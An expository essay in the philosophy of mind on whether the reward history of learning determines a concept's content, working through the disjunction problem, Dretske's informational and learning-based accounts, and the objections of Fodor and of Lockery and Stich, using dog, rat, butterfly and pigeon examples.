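# Reinforcement contingencies and concept content: whether what is rewarded in training fixes what is learned

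## Concepts, their content, and reinforcement contingencies

In the philosophy of mind, a learning-history account explains what a concept is about by how its owner learned it. For example, a child learning the word "dog" applies it to spaniels and terriers, and her parents praise her. When she applies it to a cat, they correct her. After some months she uses the word much as they do. On a learning-history account, this praise and correction make her concept a concept of dogs. One objection comes from the psychology of learning. Learners respond to the pattern of reward they believe is in force, which can differ from the actual pattern. If so, a full record of what the parents rewarded might still leave open what the child learned to think about.

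A child sees a fox at the far side of a field and says "dog". Most people would call this a mistake. Her parents' disapproval cannot be what makes it one, since they may not have heard her. Her own second thoughts cannot either, since she may never get a closer look. Her remark is false only because her concept covers dogs and not foxes. If it covered both, the remark would be true. Explaining the error therefore requires explaining why her concept is about dogs.

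The conventions of English settle what the word "dog" means, but they do not obviously settle what the child is thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a survey of theories on which thoughts are about the things that cause them, contrasts thoughts with percent signs and stop signs. People agreed on what those signs mean, whereas it seems possible to think about percentages before any such agreement exists. The puzzle therefore concerns the child's concept, which philosophers write as DOG, and her use of the word matters mainly as evidence of that concept.

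### Content and extension

The content of a concept or thought is what it is about, and it determines when applying the concept is correct. The extension of a concept is the collection of things to which it correctly applies, so the extension of DOG is all dogs and nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example of a misapplied concept. A person glimpses some crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The paper is the target, meaning the thing to which she applies the concept CAT, and it lies outside the extension of CAT. The fox in the field likewise lies outside the extension of DOG.

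Philosophers often call content "normative" because it sorts uses into correct and incorrect. The theorists surveyed in that entry mean this in roughly the sense in which a physiologist says that a gland is malfunctioning, which alone doesn't imply anything about what anybody ought to do.

Two properties are coextensive when they belong to exactly the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* gives the example of equilateral and equiangular triangles. Every equilateral triangle is equiangular and vice versa, though the two words differ in meaning. If "The figure on the board is an equilateral triangle" is true, it stays true when "equiangular" replaces "equilateral". But someone who agrees that it is trivial that an equilateral triangle is equilateral may deny that it is trivial that an equilateral triangle is equiangular. A context is extensional if coextensive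 terms can be swapped in it without changing whether the sentence is true, and intensional if they can't. Logicians draw finer distinctions, but they matter little here.

Terms for the same thing, such as "water" and "H2O", cannot always be exchanged in reports of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* gives the example of Thales, who could believe that there was water in a cup without believing that there was H2O in it. Followers of Gottlob Frege think this shows that the two concepts differ in content. Fodor, an American philosopher who shaped much of the debate about content, came to think that they have the same content and differ only as mental symbols. The fox example is a problem for both views because "dog" and "dog or fox", unlike "water" and "H2O", have different extensions.

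Concepts with different extensions can still apply to the same things within a limited sample. If the child meets plenty of dogs and no foxes during her training, "dog" and "dog or fox" are coextensive in that training set. The sentence "Praise mostly came when a dog was present" is extensional, so if it is true of her training, "Praise mostly came when a dog or a fox was present" is also true of it. "She thinks that a dog is present" is intensional, so it can be true even if "She thinks that a dog or a fox is present" is false. A learning-history account has to get from sentences that record the training to sentences that report the thought, and one can fairly ask what supplies the extra discrimination.

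### The naturalistic constraint

The parents' intention to teach their child about dogs does not fully explain why her concept is about dogs, because that intention is itself about dogs. This appeal to intention explains one thought's content by assuming another's.

Most philosophers who offer learning-history accounts accept a rule against such borrowing. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, required a theory to complete the formula "R represents S if and only if C" without using intentional or semantic terms in C, such as "means", "true", "believes" or "intends". He imposed this rule because he worried that aboutness might have no place in the natural order, and a theory that already contains states with content does nothing to relieve that worry. Paul Grice, for example, held that a speaker means something by an utterance when, roughly, she intends it to affect her audience by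 way of their recognising that intention. This may well be right about speech, but it doesn't explain the content of the speaker's intention.

In *Naturalising Representational Content*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2013) gives a somewhat broader version. He says a naturalistic account must connect content, in an explanatory way, with properties that are "non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative". It must also be compatible with the claim that physical facts fix the facts about content, so that two situations could not differ in content without differing physically. Shea does not require that content reduce to anything in physics, and he leaves open whether some looser position also counts as naturalism. A philosopher who rejects the constraint can appeal to the parents' intentions without inconsistency, but she then needs to explain those intentions or give a reason for thinking that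 no explanation is needed.

### The disjunction problem

Causes and correlations satisfy the constraint and are the obvious starting point. Smoke in a forest means fire, and the rings in a tree stump mean a certain number of years of growth, without anyone intending it. Philosophers call this natural meaning. It is limited as an explanation of thought because it leaves no room for falsehood. A thought can be false and still have a meaning, but smoke means fire in this sense only if there was a fire.

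Suppose some state of a child's brain is her symbol for dogs, and that it has this content because dogs cause it. A fox seen across a field in the evening causes it too. Intuitively, the symbol still means dog, so the child is wrong. But if a symbol's content depends on what causes it, and foxes are among the causes, the symbol could instead mean dog-or-fox, in which case the child is right. The disjunction problem is to explain why a symbol that both dogs and some foxes trigger means dog and not dog-or-fox.

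Fodor sharpened the difficulty by appealing to correlation. Suppose dogs cause 95 of every 100 occurrences of the symbol and foxes cause the other five. The symbol is then a slightly unreliable sign of dogs and a perfectly reliable sign of dogs-or-foxes. If a symbol represents whatever it correlates with best, this one represents dogs-or-foxes. Any further cause can be added to the disjunction in the same way, so every apparent error counts as a correct use of the symbol.

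Shea gives good reason to think that content need not follow the best correlation. An animal's internal state may correlate much more tightly with a pattern of shadow on its retina than with predators, yet predators are the more plausible content. This seems to me a strong point against the simple rule that content follows the best correlation, whatever theory of content one holds, but it does not supply a better rule.

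Things other than foxes might also cause the symbol when no dog is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories mentions a dose of LSD, a set of electrodes, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" In the 1970s, the philosopher Dennis Stampe introduced an early remedy, which was to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. The child does not confuse foxes with dogs in good light and at close range, so foxes are excluded. The remedy helps with distance and fog, but it does not exclude the question, which people ask and answer in normal conditions. Fodor had two further objections. If only dogs in good light count, perhaps the symbol means dog-in-good-light. And even if the symbol means dog when the light is good, something still has to explain why it keeps that meaning at dusk, when it could just as well mean dog-or-fox. The second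 objection applies directly to the child, whose error happened at dusk.

### Reinforcement contingencies

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a response by an event that follows it, such as food or praise. A reinforcement contingency exists when reward or correction depends on a stimulus, a response, or both. In the child's training, praise depends both on her saying "dog" and on what is in front of her when she says it.

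Psychologists measure the strength of such a dependence in several ways. A common measure compares how often reward comes when some feature F is present with how often it comes when F is absent:

ΔP = P(reward | F) − P(reward | not F)

The value is 1 if reward always comes with F and never without it, 0 if F makes no difference, and negative if F makes reward less likely. Suppose the child says "dog" on fifty occasions and her parents are attentive but not perfect.

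| When she says "dog" | Praise | No praise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog is present | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| No dog is present | 2 | 18 | 20 |

If F is the presence of a dog, ΔP = 27/30 − 2/20 = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is a strong contingency. But if no fox appeared on any of the fifty occasions, the presence of a dog or a fox divides the occasions into the same two rows, so ΔP for that feature is also 0.8.

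Contingency in this sense is more than reward and stimulus occurring together, and animals are sensitive to the difference. *Contingency in Learning* (Gallistel, 2011) describes a classic 1968 experiment in which Robert Rescorla kept constant how often a signal and a shock occurred together, and varied how often shocks came without the signal. When shocks never came without the signal, the animals responded strongly to it, even if only one signal in ten brought a shock. As unsignalled shocks became more frequent, the signal became less useful for predicting when a shock would come, and the response weakened. When shocks were equally likely with and without the signal, the animals did not respond to it at all.

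Still, ΔP is a crude measure. Rescorla's signals lasted two minutes, with about ten minutes between them, and to fill in the table one has to divide the gaps into imaginary two-minute trials. Gallistel calls these trials a fiction, and he thinks the problem is worse when reward depends on what the animal does, because such procedures have no trials. The child's table avoids this problem only because it leaves out the occasions on which she might have spoken but didn't, which nobody could count. ΔP also ignores delay, although a reward that comes an hour late teaches less. Gallistel prefers a measure from information theory, the percentage by which knowing about one event reduces uncertainty about when or whether another will happen. The choice of measure hardly matters for the question about content, because any measure that takes only the record of occasions as input must give the same value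 to two features that coincide on every occasion.

The contingency discussed so far is a fact about the training that an observer could record. This is the objective contingency. The apparent contingency is the one the learner takes to hold, whether or not it does, and whether or not taking it to hold amounts to having a belief. Two different things can therefore stand between the training and the concept.

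Underdetermination occurs when the objective contingency fits several properties equally well. For example, the child's fifty occasions fit both dog and dog-or-fox, and training that rewards only responses to red triangles fits both red and triangular.

Mismatch occurs when the apparent contingency differs from the objective one. For example, the child might think her parents are praising her for speaking loudly when they care only about the animal.

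Better training can remove much underdetermination. If we show the child some foxes and correct her when she calls them dogs, the two features no longer coincide. It is less clear that this fixes mismatch, because a child with the wrong idea of what earns praise may keep that idea when she sees the new examples.

### Why philosophers turned to learning

Despite these difficulties, reward and correction have attracted theorists of content because, unlike a bare correlation, they provide a standard that a particular use of a concept can fail to meet.

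Functions seem to provide such a standard. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, but the thermometer's function is to indicate temperature, so some of its readings are wrong. A thermometer gets its function from its makers' intentions, which the naturalistic constraint doesn't allow us to appeal to. Natural selection might supply functions without intentions. If rabbits with neurons that respond to dogs freeze in time and outlive their rivals, then perhaps those neurons have the function of registering dogs, and they misfire when something else sets them off. There are disputes about whether selection can give the neurons the function of registering dogs rather than things that merely look like dogs. Even apart from those disputes, evolution seems to be the wrong process to explain the content of most human concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia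 of Philosophy entry reports the worry that brains are too plastic, and too different from one another, for selection to have shaped individual representations, and that if it had, people would have innate ideas of skyscrapers and movie stars.

Learning works within a single lifetime and can produce concepts of skyscrapers as easily as concepts of dogs. It resembles natural selection in that rewarded responses persist and corrected ones tend to die out. On the developmental account, a teacher trains the child's symbol on real dogs, in good light, and corrects her when foxes or stuffed dogs trigger it. The symbol thereby acquires the function of responding to dogs. If a fox triggers it later, the symbol keeps the content it acquired in training, so the child's thought is false. All of this can be described as a causal sequence in which an animal appears, the child makes a sound, the teacher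 smiles or frowns, and the child becomes more or less likely to make that sound next time. The account therefore seems to provide a standard of correctness without mentioning what anybody meant. It is the core of the approach that the American philosopher Fred Dretske took in two books of the 1980s.

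## Dretske's accounts of content from learning

In the first of those books, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske tried to build content out of information, which he took to exist whether or not anyone is there to interpret it. Light from a distant star, for example, carried information about the star's chemistry before there were any chemists. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) called information "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured". Information in his sense can't be false, so he had to explain how beliefs built from it can be. He hoped that learning would explain this.

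### Carrying information

Dretske's definition uses conditional probability:

r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here r is a signal, s is what it carries information about, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability that there is petrol, given the gauge's reading, is 1. The second condition excludes what the receiver already knew. Mentioning knowledge seems to breach the naturalistic constraint, but Dretske thinks k can be removed by applying the same definition to what the receiver knows, and repeating this until no knowledge is left.

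Dretske has several reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1, demanding as that is. If .9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is brown and the information that it is a dog without carrying the information that it is a brown dog. For example, if the signal made each .91 probable and the two were independent, the probability of a brown dog would be only about .83. Dretske also thinks that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A, much as a photocopy of a photocopy preserves the text. This xerox principle fails for any threshold below 1, because each link can pass the threshold when the whole chain does not. He also thinks that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls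 and 6 white ones doesn't know, before looking, that it is red, even though the probability is .94.

Hardly anything seems to meet this standard, since the spring in a gauge might always break, or a prankster might move the needle. Dretske answers that engineers who measure a channel hold some conditions fixed and give changes in them a probability of 0. He calls these the channel conditions and admits that the choice of what to include is partly pragmatic. So the probability of 1 is always relative to these fixed conditions, which matters for the fox example.

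The probabilities must also reflect a lawful dependence. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room but not of the room next door, even if both are at 72°F, because it would have read 72°F however cold the other room was. The same applies to coextensive properties. Suppose that every sphere in some domain happens to be plastic. A state of an animal's brain may depend on a thing's being spherical but not on its being plastic. It then carries the information that the thing is spherical but not that it is plastic, a distinction that cannot be drawn with a record-based measure such as ΔP.

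Dretske loses this advantage when a law connects the properties. Anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. If a sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then by the xerox principle the sound carries both pieces of information. Dretske describes the second as nested in the first.

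The definition does not solve the disjunction problem. If foxes sometimes trigger the child's symbol, the symbol carries only the information that a dog or a fox is present. Dretske therefore needs a reason to focus on a period when the probability of a dog, given the symbol, was 1.

### The learning period

When the child looks at a spaniel, her experience carries a great deal of information about its colour and posture and about the carpet it is lying on. To think of it simply as a dog, she has to single out one piece of information from her experience and discard the rest, a process Dretske calls digitalization. The resulting thought differs from the experience roughly as the statement "that is an apple" differs from a photograph of the apple. In Fodor's sharper version of the rule, a state digitalizes the most specific information it carries about a thing, such as that it is a square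 rather than that it is a rectangle.

Children acquire this ability in lessons. To teach a child what a bird is, we show her birds and other things and give her feedback, until something in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. Dretske says that how this happens is, as far as he is concerned, a miracle. But in a passage Fodor quotes from the 1981 book, he notes the care taken during learning to make signals strong enough to deliver the required information.

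Later the child sees an airplane and says "bird". The airplane has triggered a structure of the type that developed to encode the information that something is a bird. This occurrence doesn't carry that information, because there is no bird, but Dretske holds that it still has the content its type acquired in learning, so the child has a false belief. He compares the structure to a patch of blue ink on a map. The patch means water because map-makers use such patches to carry that information, and a patch still means water if a careless map-maker prints it in the wrong place. The structure in the child's head gets its role from learning rather than from people assigning it one.

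Dretske then raises a difficulty for his account. Every sample of water on which a child trains contains oxygen atoms, and this is no accident. Why, then, does she learn the concept WATER and not the concept of something with oxygen atoms in it? He replies that if we tested her with rust or air, which contain oxygen atoms, she would not call them water. Her teachers rewarded only responses to things containing oxygen, but that does not show that she became sensitive to oxygen. Her concept depends on the properties that actually cause her response. If the training went reasonably well, those properties carry the information that the stuff is water, or some approximation to it that she may refine later.

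On the 1981 account, then, an internal structure gets its content by coming to respond selectively, during the learning period, to the information that something is F. Praise and correction help produce that sensitivity, but they do not determine which property it is a sensitivity to. The reply about oxygen implies that if a teacher rewards responses to one property and the pupil becomes sensitive to another, her concept is about the property she became sensitive to. Even this early version therefore ties content less closely to the objective contingency than the story of the patient teacher suggests.

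### Fodor's objections

Fodor called the appeal to a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". He objected first that there is no principled point at which a child stops practising with a symbol and starts to use it in earnest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories notes that children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time, and that some learning may last a lifetime. Fodor allowed that idealization might help a little, but doubted it could produce a boundary rigorous enough to support the distinction between truth and falsity.

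Dretske could answer that the boundary of the learning period is vague, but tolerably so. Perhaps there is no fact about whether a two-year-old is wrong when she calls a fox a "dog", but there can still be one when she does it at thirty. It would be worse to define the end of learning as the point at which the symbol becomes a perfect indicator. In his discussion of Fodor's and Dretske's covariation theories (*Meaning and Mental Representation*, "Covariance II" and the following chapter), the philosopher Robert Cummins points out that organisms seem to learn to identify things without ever doing so perfectly, so under that definition there might not be any learning periods.

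Fodor also noted that a learning period can explain error only for learned symbols, so innate information could never be false on this account. This is a problem for a theory of all mental content, but a defender of learning-history accounts can limit the claim to learned concepts and use another theory for the rest.

His main objection rests on the fact that information depends on what would happen as well as on what does happen. Suppose that during training the child produces her symbol in response to every dog and nothing else. Some time after training ends, a fox triggers the symbol, and Dretske wants to say that her thought is false. But the end of training did not change the child, so the fox would presumably have triggered the symbol had it appeared just before training ended. The symbol was therefore lawfully tied to dogs or foxes even during training, so its content is dog-or-fox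 and the later thought is true.

Dretske can't dismiss the fox because it never appeared, since he had to appeal to what would have happened in order to separate spherical things from plastic ones. Fodor also reports Dretske's view of a planet that has both water and XYZ, an imaginary liquid superficially just like water. Dretske holds that someone there who learns the concept from samples of only one of the liquids has a concept that covers both. If the concept covers a liquid she never encountered, it is hard to see why the fox shouldn't count too.

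The most promising reply to Fodor appeals to the conditions under which the child was taught. The fox that fooled her was across a field at dusk, and a careful teacher would not have shown her anything under those conditions. If she had seen the same fox up close in good light, she might well have recognized that it wasn't a dog. If so, good light was one of the channel conditions of her training. Relative to those conditions, the symbol did carry the information that a dog was present, and Fodor's claim about the last minute of training is false.

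This reply works for mistakes that better viewing would prevent. But it turns the learning period into a version of the appeal to normal conditions, so one can ask again why the symbol doesn't mean dog-in-good-light. Cummins similarly objects that Dretske is essentially saying that a state represents what it would correlate with under ideal conditions, and implausibly adding that those conditions actually obtain during learning. The reply also doesn't help with a child who has never met a fox and would call one "dog" even up close. Dretske could say that she has so far acquired only an approximation to DOG, one that covers foxes. Her parents would then be changing her concept when they correct her, although they would say they were correcting a mistake.

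Fodor himself suggested another way out for Dretske. The teacher would have corrected the child if a fox had triggered the symbol during training, but not if a dog had. This distinguishes dogs from foxes even for a child who confuses them in good light. Fodor rejected the suggestion because it abandons the principle that correlations between symbols and the world determine content. He also thought it depends on the teacher's intention to reward only responses to dogs, which already has content.

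An account of content could try to appeal to the parents' corrections without appealing to their intentions. A disposition to frown when a child says "dog" in front of a fox is a causal fact about a person, and an observer could record it without knowing what the person meant. But parents make mistakes, and at dusk they might have nodded when the child called the fox a dog. If their dispositions fix the content of the child's symbol, it covers dogs plus any foxes that would have fooled her parents, and those foxes are difficult to exclude without mentioning what the parents were trying to teach. It might be better to look for learning without a teacher, where the correction comes from the surroundings, as when an animal eats something foul. Dretske's later work moved in this direction.

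### From information to function

Dretske's 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, which Cummins examines at length, made content depend on what a state has the function of indicating. His example was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets align with the earth's field and lead the bacteria downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. In southern bacteria the magnets point the other way, so a southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. One could say that its magnets misrepresented the direction of oxygen-free water, or equally that they correctly represented the direction of a magnetic field that was no longer a good guide.

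Dretske thought we have no good reason to prefer the first description for such a simple creature. The case is different if an animal has several ways of detecting the same condition, and more so if it can be conditioned, since new cues can then come to trigger the same internal state. No fixed set of cues matches the state over the animal's life. Only the distant condition that the cues all indicate stays the same, so if the state has one function throughout, its function must be to indicate that condition. This is a good reason to think that learners represent dogs rather than patterns on their retinas.

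Cummins accepts that Dretske's argument from learning is progress, but he thinks that correlation under ideal conditions accounts for all of that progress and that the talk of functions adds nothing. If mice and shrews both trigger a symbol, we still have to ask whether its function is to correlate with mice alone. The dissertation *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) likewise concluded that Dretske's appeal to learning had not shown how misrepresentation is possible. Dretske needed to explain how learning gives a state one function and not another.

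### The rat, the light and the lever

The second book, *Explaining Behavior* (1988), gives such an explanation, although Dretske came to it through a different problem. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) introduces the problem with the example of Fred, who gets up and walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. Electrical impulses from his nervous system make his muscles contract. If neuroscience can explain every contraction, it isn't obvious what remains for the content of Fred's belief to explain.

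Dretske starts from the view that behaviour is a process in which an internal state C causes a bodily movement M. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything, because the cause lies outside the rat. Dretske distinguishes the triggering cause, which sets off the process on a particular occasion, from the structuring cause, which explains why C causes M rather than some other movement in that animal.

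Lockery and Stich illustrate the difference between triggering and structuring causes with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The triggering cause is the rising temperature, which bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit that started the motor. The temperature doesn't explain why the friend connected a thermostat to the door. Whatever led him to do that, perhaps a wish to let the dog out in hot weather or to play a joke, is the structuring cause.

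Dretske uses "indication" for a reliable correlation by which one state carries information about another. Such correlations are common. A wide fifth ring in a tree stump indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year, and if the tree stood in a dry region, the ring may also indicate that a lot of rain fell that year. But an indicator represents only what it has the function of indicating. The metal strip, like a thermometer, gets its function from somebody's intentions, so Dretske needed a process that gives indicators functions without anyone intending it. He found one in operant conditioning, in which reward depends on what the animal does.

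A hungry rat is in a box with a lever and a light. Pressing the lever brings food when the light is on and nothing when it is off.

1. Before training, some state C in the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, but C has no particular effect on the rat's paws.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. In the simplest version, P(food | press, light on) = 1 and P(food | press, light off) = 0.
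3. As this happens repeatedly, C gradually comes to cause the pressing movement M. Dretske calls this the recruitment of C.
4. The rat has many other internal states that could have acquired control of M. C acquired it because C indicated the light and the food depended on the light.
5. C's indicating the light is therefore a structuring cause of the rat's behaviour, and C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light.

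If some disturbance in the rat's brain later sets off C in the dark, the rat presses the lever and C misrepresents the light as being on. Dretske regards C as a belief, or at least a proto-belief. He borrows the idea that a belief is a map by which we steer from the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong, and C now guides what the rat does. C's content also helps explain why the rat presses the lever, since the rat is wired to press when C occurs because of what C indicates.

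On the 1988 account, C gets its content from the fact that it gained control of M because it indicated F. This requires that C indicated F and that the reward for M depended on F. The objective contingency therefore has a larger role than in the 1981 account, where the reward mattered only as a means of making the child sensitive to something. The rat was already sensitive to the light and learned to act on it. Dretske does not mention what the rat takes the food to depend on, in either sense of "take".

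Several of Fodor's complaints lose force against this version. The experimenter's intentions are irrelevant, since a bush whose berries ripened only in sunlight could train an animal in the same way. The account also doesn't need a definite end to training, because C acquires its content when the fact that it indicates the light begins to explain what the rat does. C's control over the rat's behavior develops gradually, so that moment is somewhat vague, but tolerably so. This version also has a better answer to the objection that a fox might have appeared during the child's lesson. The content of her symbol now depends on what explains her wiring, and a fox that never appeared had no effect on that wiring.

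### Sea slugs and butterflies

Dretske wrote about C and M without saying where to find them in a brain. Lockery and Stich compared his scheme with what neurobiologists knew in 1989 and thought it fitted well. Physiologists had long known of neurons whose activity varies with particular stimuli, and they could produce twitches, scratches and blinks by stimulating suitable regions of the brain and spinal cord. They knew little about operant conditioning at the cellular level, but much more about classical conditioning, in which the reinforcing event depends on a stimulus and not on anything the animal does.

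Physiologists understood learning best in *Aplysia*, a sea slug with a simple nervous system. The slug withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, and a shock to the tail makes it withdraw the gill much more strongly. Experimenters paired the activity of one sensory neuron from the siphon with tail shocks and left another unpaired. Only the gill's response to the paired neuron grew. Physiologists traced the change to the connection between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron that moves the gill. In Dretske's terms, the sensory neuron is C, the motor neuron produces M, and the slug's nervous system strengthens the connection from the neuron that indicated the stimulus paired with the shock.

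The match isn't perfect, since learning in *Aplysia* strengthens an existing connection, whereas Dretske's wiring examples suggest that learning creates new ones. Lockery and Stich reasonably consider this unimportant, because the neuron's indicating a touch still explains why that connection was strengthened and not another. The evidence supports recruitment as a mechanism, but it is less informative about content, because an experimenter can see which neuron gained control of the gill without knowing whether the neuron represents a touch, a touch at that place, or something that precedes a shock.

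Lockery and Stich think the account fails for human thought because human beliefs are more specific than anything recruitment could produce. Fred's belief that there is beer in the fridge differs from a belief that there is ale or stout. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would be. Fred can even believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without knowing how to tell diamonds from fakes. This last example is especially hard for the account because Fred seems to have no internal state that indicates diamonds as opposed to good imitations, and therefore nothing suitable for learning to recruit. Dretske might set the example aside, because he said in 1983 that he was describing an elementary kind of concept learning, in which someone shows the learner examples. But Lockery and Stich read his 1988 book as claiming that human beliefs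 differ from a rat's mainly in belonging to a richer network. If that is his claim, he needs to explain how Fred can have the belief about the diamond.

Their other argument applies to elementary learning too. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting poison from the milkweed they feed on. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but are harmless. A bird eats several poisonous monarchs, one monarch that contains no poison, and a viceroy or two, and it learns to avoid anything that looks like a monarch. Some state C in the bird now causes this avoidance, and C could represent poisonous monarchs, monarchs in general, or monarchs and viceroys together.

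Dretske's rule is that C represents the condition whose indication explains why C causes M. Only the noxious monarchs made the bird sick, so Lockery and Stich conclude that, by this rule, C represents noxious monarchs. They find this implausible and use the rat to show why. Suppose food now follows only some of the presses made while the light is on. By the same reasoning, C would represent only the flashes that came with food. But the rat learns about the light and keeps pressing during flashes that bring no food, and it cannot distinguish the two kinds of flash. If we therefore let C represent everything the animal cannot tell apart, C represents viceroys as well as monarchs. By the same step, it represents whatever else triggers it, so the bird can never be wrong.

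An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose the bird eats seven noxious monarchs, one harmless monarch, two viceroys and ten other insects, and only the noxious monarchs taste bad. With a foul taste in place of reward, ΔP for each candidate is as follows.

| Feature F | P(foul taste given F) | P(foul taste without F) | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noxious monarch | 7/7 | 0/13 | 1.00 |
| Monarch | 7/8 | 0/12 | 0.88 |
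| Monarch or viceroy | 7/10 | 0/10 | 0.70 |

The narrowest feature has the strongest contingency with the foul taste, while the widest matches what triggers C. Neither measure selects monarchs, although many people would say that the bird has learned about monarchs and that viceroys fool it. A defender of Dretske might point out that the bird has no separate indicator of poison to recruit, so the selection depends partly on which indicators the bird has. That counts against noxious monarchs as the content, but it also counts against monarchs, since the bird has no indicator that separates them from viceroys.

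What C represents depends on how strictly indication is defined. Lockery and Stich describe it as a strong or lawful correlation. On that definition C indicates all three candidates, and the choice between them depends on the word "because". If indication requires a probability of 1, as carrying information did in Dretske's 1981 account, then C indicates neither monarchs nor noxious monarchs, because viceroys also triggered it during the bird's training. C then represents monarchs-or-viceroys, and the bird makes no mistake when it avoids a viceroy. The bird could still be wrong about a falling leaf, provided that leaves could not have triggered C under the conditions in which it learned. But this requires Dretske to distinguish the conditions of learning from later ones, as he did in 1981.

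Lockery and Stich think the account has some value, because a complete description of the bird's circuitry would not explain why this bird avoids viceroys when another of the same species eats them. Explaining that requires the bird's history and the correlations in its surroundings. They leave open whether explaining the bird's behaviour also requires a notion of misrepresentation, and say that they would not be disappointed if it didn't. A theory of concepts, however, must account for error, because it has to specify which of the features that occurred together in training the learner's concept is about.

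## When training rewards several properties at once

Training can leave open which property a learner has learned to respond to, even when the learner easily distinguishes the properties, unlike the bird that avoids viceroys because it cannot tell them from monarchs. Suppose a hungry pigeon that sees both colour and shape well is shown either a red triangle or a green circle on a screen. During training, the pigeon pecks 60 times at the red triangle and gets food 54 times. It pecks 40 times at the green circle and gets food twice. It might have learned to peck at red things, at triangles, or at something else.

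### What the record leaves open

In the pigeon's training, every red item was a triangle and every triangle was red, so the two properties were coextensive. The two colours and two shapes allow four kinds of item, but the pigeon saw only two of them.

| Item | Pecks | Food | Red | Triangular | Red or triangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 60 | 54 | yes | yes | yes |
| Green circle | 40 | 2 | no | no | no |
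| Red circle | 0 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Green triangle | 0 | 0 | no | yes | yes |

Redness was present for 60 of the hundred pecks and absent for the other 40, so the contingency between redness and food is:

ΔP = 54/60 − 2/40 = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

Triangularity divides the pecks into the same 60 and 40, so its ΔP is also 0.85. Being red or triangular has the same ΔP, as does being both red and triangular. These features differ only in whether they apply to red circles and green triangles, and the pigeon never saw either. Another thousand red triangles would make the estimate of ΔP more precise but would not favour any feature over the others.

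The number of rival features grows quickly with the number of ways items can differ. If n kinds of item are possible and training includes m of them, there are 2^(n−m) ways of classifying items that agree about everything in training and differ elsewhere. For the pigeon this is 2^(4−2), or four. If the items could also differ in size, brightness and orientation, with two values for each, there would be 32 possible kinds. Training on two of them would leave 2^30 classifications open, more than a billion. Most are bizarre, and no pigeon would learn them, but that is because of how pigeons learn. The bizarre classifications fit the record of pecks and food as well as the sensible ones do.

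Training still rules out many features. Greenness has a ΔP of −0.85, so food clearly did not teach the pigeon to peck at green things. But a learning-history account must explain why the pigeon's state is about one of the remaining features rather than another.

The blog post *Darwin was wrong?* (2009) uses a similar example, with a rat and a bar, to pose a dilemma for the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner. Roughly, Skinner's principle was that an animal learns to do in a given situation whatever brought reward in that situation. If "learns" is extensional here, a pigeon that learned to peck at red things also learned to peck at triangles, and at everything else that coincided with red. That is almost certainly false, since somebody could find a coincident feature that makes no difference to the pigeon. If "learns" is intensional, the pigeon may have learned about red and not about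 triangles, but the principle does not imply that it learned about one rather than the other. The post credits this dilemma to Fodor, who saw it in the linguist Noam Chomsky's criticism of Skinner.

### "Selects" and "selects for"

Fodor's fullest statement of the problem, *Against Darwinism* (2008), concerns evolution. Suppose that frogs snap at flies, and that where they live all the flies are small black dots and all the small black dots are flies. If natural selection favours frogs that catch flies, it also favours frogs that catch black dots, because they are the same frogs making the same catches. This makes "selects" extensional. "Selects for" is intensional, because selection for catching flies need not be selection for catching black dots, even if the two always go together.

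This matters for theories that explain content by natural selection. Such a theory might hold that a state of the frog's brain is about flies because selection favoured it for detecting flies. Fodor thinks this is circular, because it explains one intensional notion by another. If the theorist says only that the state was selected, and not what it was selected for, she avoids the circularity but can no longer say whether the state is about flies or black dots.

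His argument against the theory of natural selection itself goes roughly as follows.

1. To explain why a trait is common, the theory must say that there was selection for that trait.
2. If two traits are coextensive, selection for one differs from selection for the other only if certain counterfactuals are true. These are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, for example if most of the black dots had been pellets.
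3. Such counterfactuals could be true only because of the intentions of an agent who does the selecting, or because of laws about which traits win.
4. Natural selection is not an agent.
5. There are probably no laws of that kind.

Fodor concludes that the theory cannot explain how traits are distributed in populations. He does not doubt that species evolved from common ancestors.

An example with an agent helps explain the third step. Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, and the ones that sell best happen to have elaborate roots. She is selecting for market value, not for roots, because she has market value in mind. If plants with short roots sold better, she would breed those. Fodor thinks that writers who describe evolution as the work of Mother Nature or of selfish genes rely on the same kind of explanation without justification, since nothing in evolution has anything in mind.

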